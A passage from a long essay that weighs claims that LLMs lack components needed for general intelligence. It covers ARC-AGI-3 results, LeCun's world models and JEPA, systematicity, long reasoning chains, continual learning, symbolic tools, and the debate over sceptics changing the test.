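The Provider Adapter is closer than the Standard harness to the human testers' conditions in one respect, because it preserves a model's reasoning between moves. The testers had no notepads or tools, but they could remember what they had been thinking. A person who could remember a game only through short notes would probably play badly too. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies' models, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it too. ARC Prize also can't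 inspect the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that rival developers can't use OpenAI's version.

An advantage of the Standard harness is that Astra's notes are visible. Astra uses a shorthand it made up for each game to record where objects are, what each control does, and which actions to take in what order. ARC Prize calls these notes symbolic world models. Little else carries over from one move to the next, so Astra's progress must depend heavily on the notes. By contrast, researchers who find a feature inside a network often can't tell whether the network uses it. The notes are evidence against the claim that an LLM can't represent the consequences of actions, at least in small worlds with fixed rules.

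### What ARC Prize concludes

ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, since even an AI that solved a game might need far more exploration. This prediction was testable, and it was wrong. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, wrote in a statement for OpenAI that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

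ARC Prize nevertheless does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It regards the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation, but the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. This position is consistent, but it means that the test could more easily have shown that AI is inferior to people than that it is equal to them.

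Astra may have matched people in actions without matching them in the wider efficiency that Chollet calls intelligence, because the score counts the actions a player takes in a game and ignores what the player learned before. People bring a lifetime of experience to the games, while Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read. The designers try to make prior experience useless by inventing new games, but they can't know how well this works, particularly if developers train on similar ones.

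It was certainly less cost-efficient than the human testers. The 55 semi-private games cost \$26,098 at maximum effort with the Standard harness, or about \$475 each, while ARC Prize paid human testers about \$13 for each game they tried, plus \$5 if they finished it. This shortfall may shrink as computing gets cheaper.

ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't test continual learning. Neither harness changes Astra's parameters, so whatever Astra works out about a game exists only in its notes and saved reasoning. A human tester who returned a month later would probably remember something of how the game worked, but Astra would have to start again unless someone had kept those records.

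## What happened to components said to be missing

Long before the ARC-AGI puzzles existed, critics were naming components they said neural networks lacked, so some of their claims are old enough to check. Five of these components have shaped the argument about LLMs: physical common sense, the recombination of familiar parts, long chains of reasoning, lasting memory, and the manipulation of symbols. AI systems now do much of what critics said they couldn't. If a bigger model of the same kind acquires the missing component, the permanence premise was false, but if developers had to add something new, the critic may have been right about the original design.

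### Physical common sense from text

Yann LeCun made an unusually clear prediction in a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Everyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it will move too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, and that a model trained on text was therefore "never going to learn about this", even if it was "GPT 5000".

The prediction covered text-trained models of every size, so a single model could refute it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a year after LeCun spoke, GPT-4 could easily reason about physical situations of this kind. GPT-4 can also take images as input, so LeCun's defenders could make the limited objection that it wasn't trained only on text.

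A correct answer about the table proves less now than it did then, because transcripts of the interview explain in text what happens. A better test uses many unfamiliar situations. *Think Fast* (2026) describes 48 multiple-choice questions about things like dropped objects and containers with unexpected contents. The questions come from eight templates with six versions of each, so remembering one famous example doesn't help much. The 53 people in the comparison group typically needed about 27 seconds per question. But the questions are public, so a model may have been trained on them.

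LeCun wrongly assumed that a reader can learn a fact from a text only if the text states it. Few books explain that objects move with the table they are on, but many mention coffee that spilled when someone bumped a table, or a waiter who carried glasses on a tray. A network trained to predict such sentences makes fewer errors if it learns what they have in common.

Marcus had similarly concluded from the mistakes of GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, that training on large amounts of language was not enough. *My Bet*, a post on Alexander's blog, put the same questions to a later version of GPT-3, including one about adding up trophies on a table. It also tried new but similar questions, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and concluded that larger models overcome such errors. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI had also changed the training.

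Seeing what is physically possible is a different ability from answering questions about it. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes two tests designed to stop models from succeeding through superficial clues. IntPhys2 shows possible and impossible events, such as an object that stays hidden behind a screen and one that vanishes there. When Bordes and colleagues introduced it in 2025, most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, while people were nearly perfect. MVP asks the same question about two similar videos, and the correct answers are opposite. A model must answer both correctly to get credit, so the expected score from guessing is $1/2 \times 1/2 = 25\%$. Krojer and colleagues reported in 2025 that people scored 92.9% and the best openly available model scored 40.2%.

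LeCun's prediction about text was therefore wrong, but in 2025 models still fell far short at judging physical events on video. They have since improved at some physical tasks, including, according to Anthropic, controlling a simulated robot. But a simulation is much more predictable than a real kitchen, and LeCun's standard is a robot that can do what a cat can do.

### LeCun's case for world models

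Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun was still calling LLMs a dead end in July. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he concedes that they are increasingly good at writing code but does not think this will lead to human-level intelligence.

One of his arguments is about quantities of data. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second. Over roughly 16,000 waking hours, a four-year-old would receive

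$$2\times10^{7}\ \text{bytes per second}\times 16{,}000\times 3{,}600\ \text{seconds}\approx 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

He estimated that the text used to train an LLM amounts to $2\times10^{13}$ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. By these figures, the child has seen about 50 times as much data.

His more recent figures are less favourable to the argument. In a 2026 speech reported by Hindustan Times, he put public internet text at about $10^{14}$ bytes and said that a child sees roughly the same amount in four years. If the totals are equal, the volume of text can't be what holds LLMs back. He could still argue that vision carries a better kind of information, but counting bytes doesn't establish that. Children who are blind from birth also learn how objects behave, mainly through touch and hearing, so a huge quantity of visual data can't be necessary for general intelligence.

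His other argument is about planning. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, partly because anyone can foresee that turning the wheel towards a cliff will send the car over it. In 2022 he said that a system without a model of the world would have to go over the cliff thousands of times to learn this. A world model in his sense predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action, so the system can try out actions in the model before it takes one.

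Predicting every detail of a video is hopeless, because the leaves on a tree can move in endlessly many ways. A language model avoids this problem by giving a probability to each token on a finite list. For video, LeCun proposed the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) in 2022. It reduces each image to a short list of numbers and predicts the next list instead of the next image, so it can leave out details such as how the leaves move.

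Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, built a small system of this kind. If $o_t$ is the image at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action, an encoder produces the numbers $z_t$ and a predictor estimates the next ones:

$$z_t=\text{enc}(o_t),\qquad \hat z_{t+1}=\text{pred}(z_t,a_t)$$

Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat z_{t+1}$ and the true $z_{t+1}$. With this goal alone, the encoder could make every prediction perfect by giving every image the same numbers, a useless solution that researchers call collapse. Maes and colleagues prevent it by adding a penalty that pushes the numbers for different images to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

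To plan, the system simulates many sequences of actions, keeps those that end closest to the goal, tries variations on them, and repeats. It carries out the first few actions of the best plan and then plans again, because errors build up in long predictions.

The system has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. It planned up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pre-trained vision networks. On Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a block into position, its success rate was 18% higher than that of PLDM, the most similar earlier system. Its prediction error, a measure of surprise, was also large when the researchers showed it physically implausible events.

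These results show that JEPA can learn enough about a simple simulated world to plan in it. They give no direct evidence that LLMs can't, because Maes and colleagues compared their system with other world models and robot-control methods, not with LLMs. Like an LLM, their predictor is a transformer. LeCun mainly wants to change what the network predicts and what data it learns from.

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports a May 2026 proof by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero that a version of JEPA recovers the true variables behind its inputs, such as an object's position and speed, up to a simple transformation. The proof requires that those variables follow a bell-shaped distribution and that the training data cover the possibilities evenly. In a test with a simulated two-jointed arm, the researchers measured recovery of the joint angles with $R^2$, which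 is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for doing no better than guessing the average. $R^2$ was about 0.95 when the data covered the arm's positions evenly and never exceeded 0.5 when the data came from an arm pursuing a goal.

This condition could be a serious obstacle in practice because most recordings of people and robots show them pursuing goals. According to Tech Times, LeCun's group stress-tested current models in a second preprint and found them brittle.

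LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to pursue world models. It raised \$1.03 billion, but Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* quotes its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, as saying that the project "starts with fundamental research" and won't have a product in three months. LeCun's proposed alternative has promising small results but has not yet been tested against the best LLMs on the tasks he says they can't do.

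### Recombining familiar parts

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks don't explain a property of human thought they called systematicity. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl", for example, can also understand "the girl loves John". A system that builds thoughts out of symbols has this property automatically, because the same parts and rules produce both sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a neural network might learn one sentence and not the other.

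Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might behave systematically, but they expected any network that did to be running a symbol system, just as silicon can. This makes their claim hard to refute by testing behaviour, but other researchers turned the claim into a prediction that networks would fail to recombine familiar parts.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). In their test, SCAN, a network has to turn commands into sequences of actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. Networks trained on a random sample of commands got more than 99% of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" alone and on combinations such as "walk twice" and "run twice", but not on any combinations containing "jump". The best score on new combinations with "jump" was 1.2%. In another version, networks trained on short action sequences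 had to produce longer ones, and the best score was about 21%.

A child who knows "walk twice" and "jump" can immediately work out "jump twice", so these scores looked like good evidence of a missing component. They came from recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, trained from scratch on SCAN alone.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni themselves found a way around the failure. They kept an ordinary transformer and changed its training. The words had different meanings in each of many short episodes, and the network had to work out the new meanings from a few examples before it answered. Memorising what "jump" meant didn't help, because the meaning would change in the next episode. The network could do well only by learning to combine the meanings it had just seen.

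The network scored at least 99.78% on three versions of SCAN that tested new combinations, including the one with "jump", but it got every item wrong in the version with longer sequences. On a similar task with invented words, it did about as well as people, who got roughly 81% right.

A large pre-trained model had already solved that version in another way. In *Least-to-Most Prompting* (2022), Denny Zhou and colleagues gave an OpenAI model 14 examples that showed how to break a long command into shorter ones and solve them in order. Using the strategy the researchers had supplied, the model scored 99.7%, compared with 16% when the examples showed step-by-step reasoning without breaking the command down.

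LLMs now do work that nobody could do by repeating familiar combinations. Claude Fable 5.2's computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, requires combining known definitions and steps in a great many new ways. Such work doesn't show that LLMs are systematic in every domain, but it does show that networks can recombine what they have learned without a separate symbolic part. The outcome favours networks' defenders on what networks can do. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim about explanation has held up better, because networks don't become systematic automatically, and Lake and Baroni had to design training that rewarded systematicity.

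### Long chains of reasoning

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models. They chose four puzzles because they could make them harder without changing the rules and check every move with a program. The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, swapping two rows of checkers, getting pairs of people across a river under restrictions on who may be together, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

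On easy puzzles, ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models were ahead on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both collapsed on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy was at or near zero by ten discs. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to spend less time reasoning, although they had plenty of their allowance left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises.

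The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later described the paper as a joke that had gone viral, but two of its objections are still worth considering.

One objection is that models ran out of room to write the $2^n-1$ moves that $n$ discs require. If each move takes ten tokens to write, ten discs need about 10,000 tokens and 13 discs need about 82,000. The Claude model in the study was limited to 64,000 tokens. This limit can therefore explain the failures with 13 or more discs, but not those with ten.

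The other objection is that some river puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't all get across in a boat that holds three people, yet the study counted the models' answers to those puzzles as failures. This objection is correct, but it doesn't apply to the version with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The models failed that one too, sometimes after only four correct moves.

A sharp collapse also doesn't have to mean that an ability suddenly gives out. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of solving the whole puzzle is

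$$p^{\,2^n-1}$$

If a model gets each move right with probability $p=0.999$, its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake is 88% for seven discs, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. The model's accuracy per move stays the same, but the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disc. LeCun has used the same kind of formula to argue that LLMs must fail at long answers. His argument only works if LLMs can't notice and repair their mistakes, and reasoning models sometimes do.

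In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles from the study by Shojaee and colleagues. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could proceed in stages, so limited output space wasn't the whole explanation. But they solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the researchers left out the impossible ones. Shojaee and colleagues were therefore right that models are weak at long, exact procedures, but wrong to treat all their results as evidence of one general limit.

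Later that year, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, as they describe in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They gave each call to a small LLM the strategy, the current position and only one move to find. Software repeated each call until one answer was ahead of the others by a set number of votes, $k$. If each call is right with probability $p$, independently of the rest, and all the wrong votes go to one alternative, the winning answer is wrong with probability

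$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k}}$$

With $p=0.99$ and a lead of three votes, the chance of making all 1,048,575 moves without an error is about 34%. A lead of four raises it to 99%. So a model that would almost certainly fail alone can almost always succeed with the help of simple software. But the researchers had divided up the problem themselves, and few problems in ordinary work can be divided so neatly.

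By late 2026, leading models can work for many hours on mathematics and programming, partly because of more reinforcement learning and better harnesses. They remain unreliable at more ordinary work, such as answering questions about spreadsheets. The evidence favours those who said that reasoning would improve with further training, but developers still have to manage the errors that critics predicted would accumulate in long tasks.

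### Learning that lasts

Of the five components, lasting learning is the one most plausibly still missing. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, defines learning as a process in which criticism, including the discovery of errors, makes knowledge a durable part of a system. By this definition, an LLM whose parameters don't change during use learns only during training.

Byrnes argues that imitation can't supply this ability. Suppose a developer trains a network to imitate a scientist, and the imitation is perfect on the day training ends. The scientist then spends a year developing a new theory. To keep imitating the scientist, the frozen network would have to work out what a human brain would have learned that year, using only a record of the scientist's experiences. This would in effect mean carrying out a year of human learning within its own calculations, which is much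 harder than imitating what people do with their present knowledge.

Developers can collect data about the new theory and train the model again. But Byrnes thinks people acquire skills very differently, since a person can enter an unfamiliar field without anyone preparing datasets and exercises first.

His argument is plausible for a year of learning, but imitation can produce some learning on a smaller scale. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Michael Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on records of other AI agents gradually improving at simple tasks. With its parameters frozen, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next at new tasks of the same kind, so it had learned some of the process of improving as well as the results. What it learned about a new task lasted only as long as the record of its attempts stayed in its input.

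That restriction matters less as models accept longer inputs, but it doesn't disappear. A million tokens is about 750,000 words of English. A person speaking 150 words per minute would say that many in 83 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work. After that, a system with a million-token limit has to drop or summarise something.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues tried to measure what AI systems lack. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten areas worth 10 points each, based on a widely accepted psychological theory of human abilities.

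| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points while memory storage stayed at zero. This pattern would be expected if a component were missing, since general weakness would have held back the other areas too. The total also shouldn't be extrapolated in a straight line to 100, because a system with perfect scores everywhere else and zero on memory storage would reach only 90. But results from two models made by one company can't establish that no LLM will ever score above zero on memory storage, and both models had frozen parameters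 by design.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that long inputs and searchable records can hide the lack of lasting memory. Developers would answer that good notes serve well enough as memory for most purposes. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this for short tasks, since Astra did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning. Notes work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as playing the violin, which a person can't learn by rereading notes from past lessons.

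The obvious remedy is to let the parameters keep changing, but new training can destroy old knowledge. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. A model with three parameters can show it. Its answer to question A is $w_1+w_2$, which should equal 1, and its answer to question B is $w_2+w_3$, which should equal 0. If all three parameters start at 0.5, A is correct and B is wrong. Ordinary training on B alone lowers $w_2$ and $w_3$ equally until both are 0, which corrects B but lowers the answer to A to 0.5. The values 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 would have made both answers correct, but training didn't reach them because the data for B included nothing about A.

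Mixing old examples with the new ones helps, but it takes a lot of computation if a model has to keep practising everything it knows. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues instead showed one copy of a model a demonstration of a new skill, then used that copy to teach a second one that couldn't see the demonstration. The second copy practises on its own answers, so its parameters change less than they would if it imitated the demonstration word for word. One model learned several skills in turn this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. Researchers still chose the skills and the demonstrations, so the method falls far short of how an employee learns a job by doing it.

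Thomas thinks changing parameters wouldn't be enough anyway, because a general intelligence must be able to extend the range of functions it can represent. He is right that an LLM's design fixes this range and that training only changes which function within it the model computes. But a human brain also has a limited number of cells and possible connections, and people still invent new theories. A fixed range might contain all the theories anyone needs, so Thomas would have to show that an LLM's range leaves out something important that the brain's includes.

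Critics of LLMs disagree about whether lasting learning is fundamental. In 2022, LeCun put continual learning among the problems that would become easy or irrelevant once researchers knew how to build world models. His company now lists persistent memory among the features of the systems it wants to build.

In late 2026, leading AI products still rely on their harnesses for lasting memory. Those who said that text prediction and bigger models would not by themselves produce lasting learning have been right so far. It is still unclear whether lasting learning needs a new kind of AI, as Byrnes thinks, or only a better way of updating the current kind.

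### Symbols, code and tools

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that minds manipulate symbols by general rules, and that neural networks without built-in machinery for this will fail outside the range of their training. In 2025 he reminded an audience that he had written about such failures in 1998, according to R&D World.

One of his early examples uses binary numbers. A network learns to copy numbers such as 0010 and 1010, all of which end in 0. People who see these examples assume that the answer to 1111 is 1111, but the network answers 1110. The reason is in the way training changes a connection's strength, $w$:

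$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\delta\,x$$

Here $x$ is the signal entering the connection, $\delta$ measures how the error depends on the signal the connection feeds into, and $\eta$ scales the adjustment. For connections from the last digit, $x$ is 0 in every example, so these connections never change. More examples of the same kind or more rounds of training won't help.

Marcus was right about that network and that data. But an LLM has other data to learn copying from, and it applies the same weights at every position in a text. The induction heads that Buckner describes can copy a sequence the model has never seen. So networks can learn something very like a general rule without anyone building it in.

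In 2022, Marcus predicted that scaling would not solve the core problems and recommended hybrid systems that combine networks with symbolic programs. When models began to use such programs, he claimed in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that this proved him right. He counts an LLM that writes and runs code as such a hybrid because a computer language is a symbol system. Part of his evidence was Grok 4's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. xAI reported that the model scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% when it could run code and search the web.

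His opponents reply that general training produced the gain. Programs that run code have existed for decades, and giving one to GPT-2 would have achieved very little. Newer models benefited because they had learned when to write a program, what to put in it and how to interpret the result. They learned this from data and reinforcement learning, without hand-written rules of reasoning.

Both sides are describing the same system, and if it needs both a capable model and a code runner to succeed, each side can credit the whole gain to the part it favors. Removing one part at a time gives better evidence of how much each matters. In the Schema experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 14 points higher when it wrote its theory of a game as a program than when it wrote it in prose. That gain is substantial, but the model kept most of its performance without the program.

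In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned 28 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Human experts translated the problems into formal mathematical languages for them, and the systems needed up to three days for some problems. A year later, a version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each earned 35 points, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI said that its model used no tools. If symbolic software were necessary for such reasoning, the newer systems should not have overtaken the 2024 systems, which combined it with neural networks. The newer systems' networks may still contain something resembling symbols, since the models constantly write mathematical notation, which is symbolic.

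Marcus also argues that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, whereas LLMs use one method for everything. According to R&D World, his favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. AlphaFold 3 is good evidence that specialised systems are useful, but weaker evidence that symbols are important, because it relies heavily on deep learning.

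He was pleased that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, agreed with him and praised his long campaign on the limitations of LLMs. But Sutton's main complaint is that LLMs don't learn from their own experience, and he is famous for arguing that general methods work better than human-designed knowledge. Critics can therefore agree that LLMs lack something while disagreeing about what it is.

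Marcus's modest claim, that models would do better with symbolic tools, has held up well. His stronger claim, that networks need built-in symbolic machinery to reason reliably beyond their training, has held up much less well in mathematics. He can still point to models that mislabel drawings or get the number of hands wrong, but those errors don't by themselves show that symbolic machinery would fix them.

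### Whom each outcome favours

Most of the five components turned out to be several abilities with different histories.

| Ability | How systems came to have it by late 2026 | Whom the outcome favours |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about everyday physics | Mostly scaling | Opponents of LeCun's 2022 prediction |
| Judging physical events on video | Still well below people in 2025 tests | LeCun, on the shortfall but not yet on the remedy |
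| Recombining familiar parts | New training methods and larger models | Defenders of neural networks |
| Reasoning in many steps | Reinforcement learning | Critics of pre-training alone, and optimists about LLMs in general |
| Carrying out very long, exact procedures | Outside software | Critics of unaided models |
| Remembering facts between sessions | Outside software | Critics of unaided models, though users may not care |
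| Learning new skills lastingly in use | Still absent from leading products | Byrnes and other critics, so far |
| Calculating with symbols | Outside software, used by models that learned to program | Marcus on the value of tools, his opponents on how models learned to use them |

Progress can be clearly credited to scaling alone only on the questions about everyday physics, and even there developers changed more than model size. This counts against the claim that larger models trained in the same way would be enough. But it gives little support to the claim that LLMs were the wrong foundation, since most of the additions were either new ways of training the same kind of network or software built around it.

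### Why the record is biased

A record of what happened to these components can't give the percentage of missing-component claims that turn out to be wrong, because nobody has a complete list of the claims. Suppose critics have named 40 components and AI systems later acquired half of them. If someone chose five of the 40 at random, systems would have acquired all five only about 2% of the time. But someone looking for five acquired components, or for five that were still missing, would have 20 to choose from.

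Some claims that a component was missing were correct, though optimists usually leave them out. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed the limits of perceptrons, early neural networks whose simplest form has a single layer. Such a network can't detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the connections have strengths $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the network switches on when the total signal exceeds a threshold $t$. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so $t$ can't be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so $w_1>t$ and $w_2>t$. But then $w_1+w_2>t$, so the network also switches on when both inputs are on, when it should stay off. No amount of training could fix this, but adding another layer did. Researchers who supplied the missing layer went on to build deep learning.

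Claims that name a test are also more likely to be recorded as failed predictions. Once critics publish a puzzle that LLMs can't solve, developers can train models on similar puzzles, and a success is easy to notice. A claim that LLMs lack wisdom or real understanding names no test that developers could train for, so people can repeat it for decades without it counting as a failed prediction.

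## The charge that sceptics keep changing the test

When a machine passes a test that a critic said it would fail, the critic can admit the mistake or say the test was bad. Chen and colleagues accuse AI sceptics of blaming the test every time. They write that a hypothesis that always predicts failure "just beyond current achievements" is "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

The charge is strongest against critics who explain away many passes in a row. Any one test may turn out to be bad, and a critic who discovers this only after a machine passes it has done nothing wrong. Suppose, though, that a critic thought beforehand that each of three tests had a one-in-eight chance of being bad. If the faults are unrelated, the chance that all three tests were bad is $(1/8)^3$, or about 0.2%. A critic who explains away all three passes is therefore relying on an unlikely coincidence, even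 if each explanation sounds reasonable. The faults could have a common cause, since training on all public data may spoil every public test at once. But then the critic should expect the next public test to be spoiled too, and should propose a private one.

According to Johnson, Chen's co-author Mikhail Belkin suggests that the resistance is emotional because the topic threatens people's standing as uniquely intelligent. That may be true of some sceptics, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and AI companies have their own motives for announcing success.

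### From Turing's list to the AI effect

Alan Turing (1950) answered people who granted that machines could do everything he had mentioned but insisted that no machine would ever do X. His examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. He noticed that people usually gave no support for such statements. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different. He compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

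Turing blamed many of these limits on lack of storage, which he thought critics had mistaken for a missing component. Until shortly before he wrote, a machine that could store even a thousand digits was very rare, and he argued that saying machines can't behave in many different ways was just saying they can't store much. He was right about variety of behaviour. As for other abilities on his list, LLMs now use words properly most of the time, but critics still have a good case that they don't learn lastingly from experience.

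Turing also found that explaining how a machine might do one of these things seldom impressed anyone, because people thought that any mechanical method must be "really rather base". In a similar reaction, which researchers now call the AI effect, people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler, in *CV*, dates his own version to about 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." People usually misquote him as saying that *artificial* intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, which sounds more like a joke about a research field. Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence and so need another name for whatever a machine or animal can do.

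Taken literally, Tesler's sentence makes scepticism true by definition. Let $H$ be the mental tasks that people can do and $M_t$ the tasks that machines can do by year $t$. The tasks that require intelligence in that year are

$$I_t = H \setminus M_t$$

which means everything in $H$ that isn't in $M_t$. No machine can ever do anything in $I_t$, so "no machine is intelligent" tells us nothing about machines. The definition also implies that people who were good at arithmetic became less intelligent when someone invented the calculator.

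But people can also change their minds about a task because they have learned something. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter says that people have been naive about which abilities would undeniably amount to intelligence in a machine. One of his examples is symbolic integration, a part of calculus in which programs already outdid the best people in most cases. Before such programs existed, everyone who could do integrals could also hold a conversation, so nobody had needed to ask whether one ability could exist without the other. A program that can only do integrals shows that integration doesn't require the ability to hold a conversation.

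### Redefining the word after a counterexample

The philosopher Antony Flew imagined a man who says no Scotsman would do a certain thing, hears of one who did, and replies that no *true* Scotsman would. A sceptic makes the same mistake if they say that intelligence is whatever it takes to pass some exam and then, when a model passes, say that *true* intelligence is something else. One can check for this by asking whether anyone held the new requirement before the model passed.

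Some requirements pass this check easily. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to Chen and colleagues, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus point out that writers on AGI wanted flexible competence in unfamiliar situations long before there were LLMs. In 2007, for example, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a broad range of environments. A critic who asks for flexibility today is using an old definition. The critic would be changing the standard only if they accepted some test as proof of flexibility and later stopped accepting it.

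A critic can also seem to change the standard when the two sides are discussing different questions. Pinker separates whether people think the way GPT-3 does from whether enlarging such models is the best way to build humanlike AI. Someone who denied that GPT-3 thinks like a person can say the same of a much better model without changing the standard.

### Arguing from ignorance

"Nobody has made a machine do X, so no machine can" is an argument from ignorance. The failure is good evidence that X is impossible only if someone would probably have succeeded by now had X been possible. For most items on Turing's list, the chance of success by 1950 was close to zero, because engineers had only just built the first electronic computers.

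The physicist Douglas Hartree avoided this mistake, and Turing agreed with him. In 1842 Ada Lovelace had written that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Hartree did not infer that no machine could think for itself, only that the machines of the time did not seem able to. Turing took him to mean that Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to believe they had this ability, not that it showed they lacked it. Turing added that the Analytical Engine might in a sense have had the ability, because with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that had it.

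An older reference article, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, shows how quickly such evidence can go out of date. It says computers don't play Go at the highest human level and calls full understanding of natural language "a distant dream". In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. The article's author had added that "never" is a long time, and the article accurately described the programs that existed when it was written.

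### The comparison with vitalism

Vitalists believed that living things contain a life force in addition to ordinary physical processes. Some opponents of the missing-component claim think "real understanding" is a similar invention, and that people will lose interest in it once they know how thinking works.

The comparison is fair if the alleged component explains nothing. In 1891 the biologist Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a newly divided sea-urchin egg, and each grew into a complete but smaller larva. Half a machine does not grow into a whole one. Driesch eventually concluded that no machine could develop as an embryo does, and that a non-physical factor, which he called entelechy, must guide the embryo. Like the people Turing criticised, he was generalising from the machines he knew. Biologists also could not use entelechy to predict the results of new experiments.

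Gregor Mendel also proposed hereditary factors that nobody could see, which biologists now call genes. But his theory predicted that certain crosses between pea plants would produce three round peas for every wrinkled one. He counted 5,474 round and 1,850 wrinkled, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. Equal numbers would have counted against the theory. We can decide whether an alleged component of intelligence is more like a gene or more like entelechy by asking what it leads us to expect that we would not expect otherwise.

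Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible. The essay says this state involves producing and resolving the doubt needed to weigh evidence. That detail suggests a test, which the words "inner state" alone would not, because a system with this ability should become less confident when the evidence is thin.

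The comparison with vitalism fails for components that critics describe in enough detail to build. Lasting learning, for example, is unlike a life force because researchers can say what it would do and are trying to add it. The vitalists were also right that the biology of 1891 lacked something essential to explaining life, since nobody yet understood genes or the structure of DNA, but they were wrong about what kind of thing was missing. If intelligence depends on the new mathematics that Rodney Brooks imagined, today's critics could likewise be right that something is missing, even if no mysterious substance is involved.

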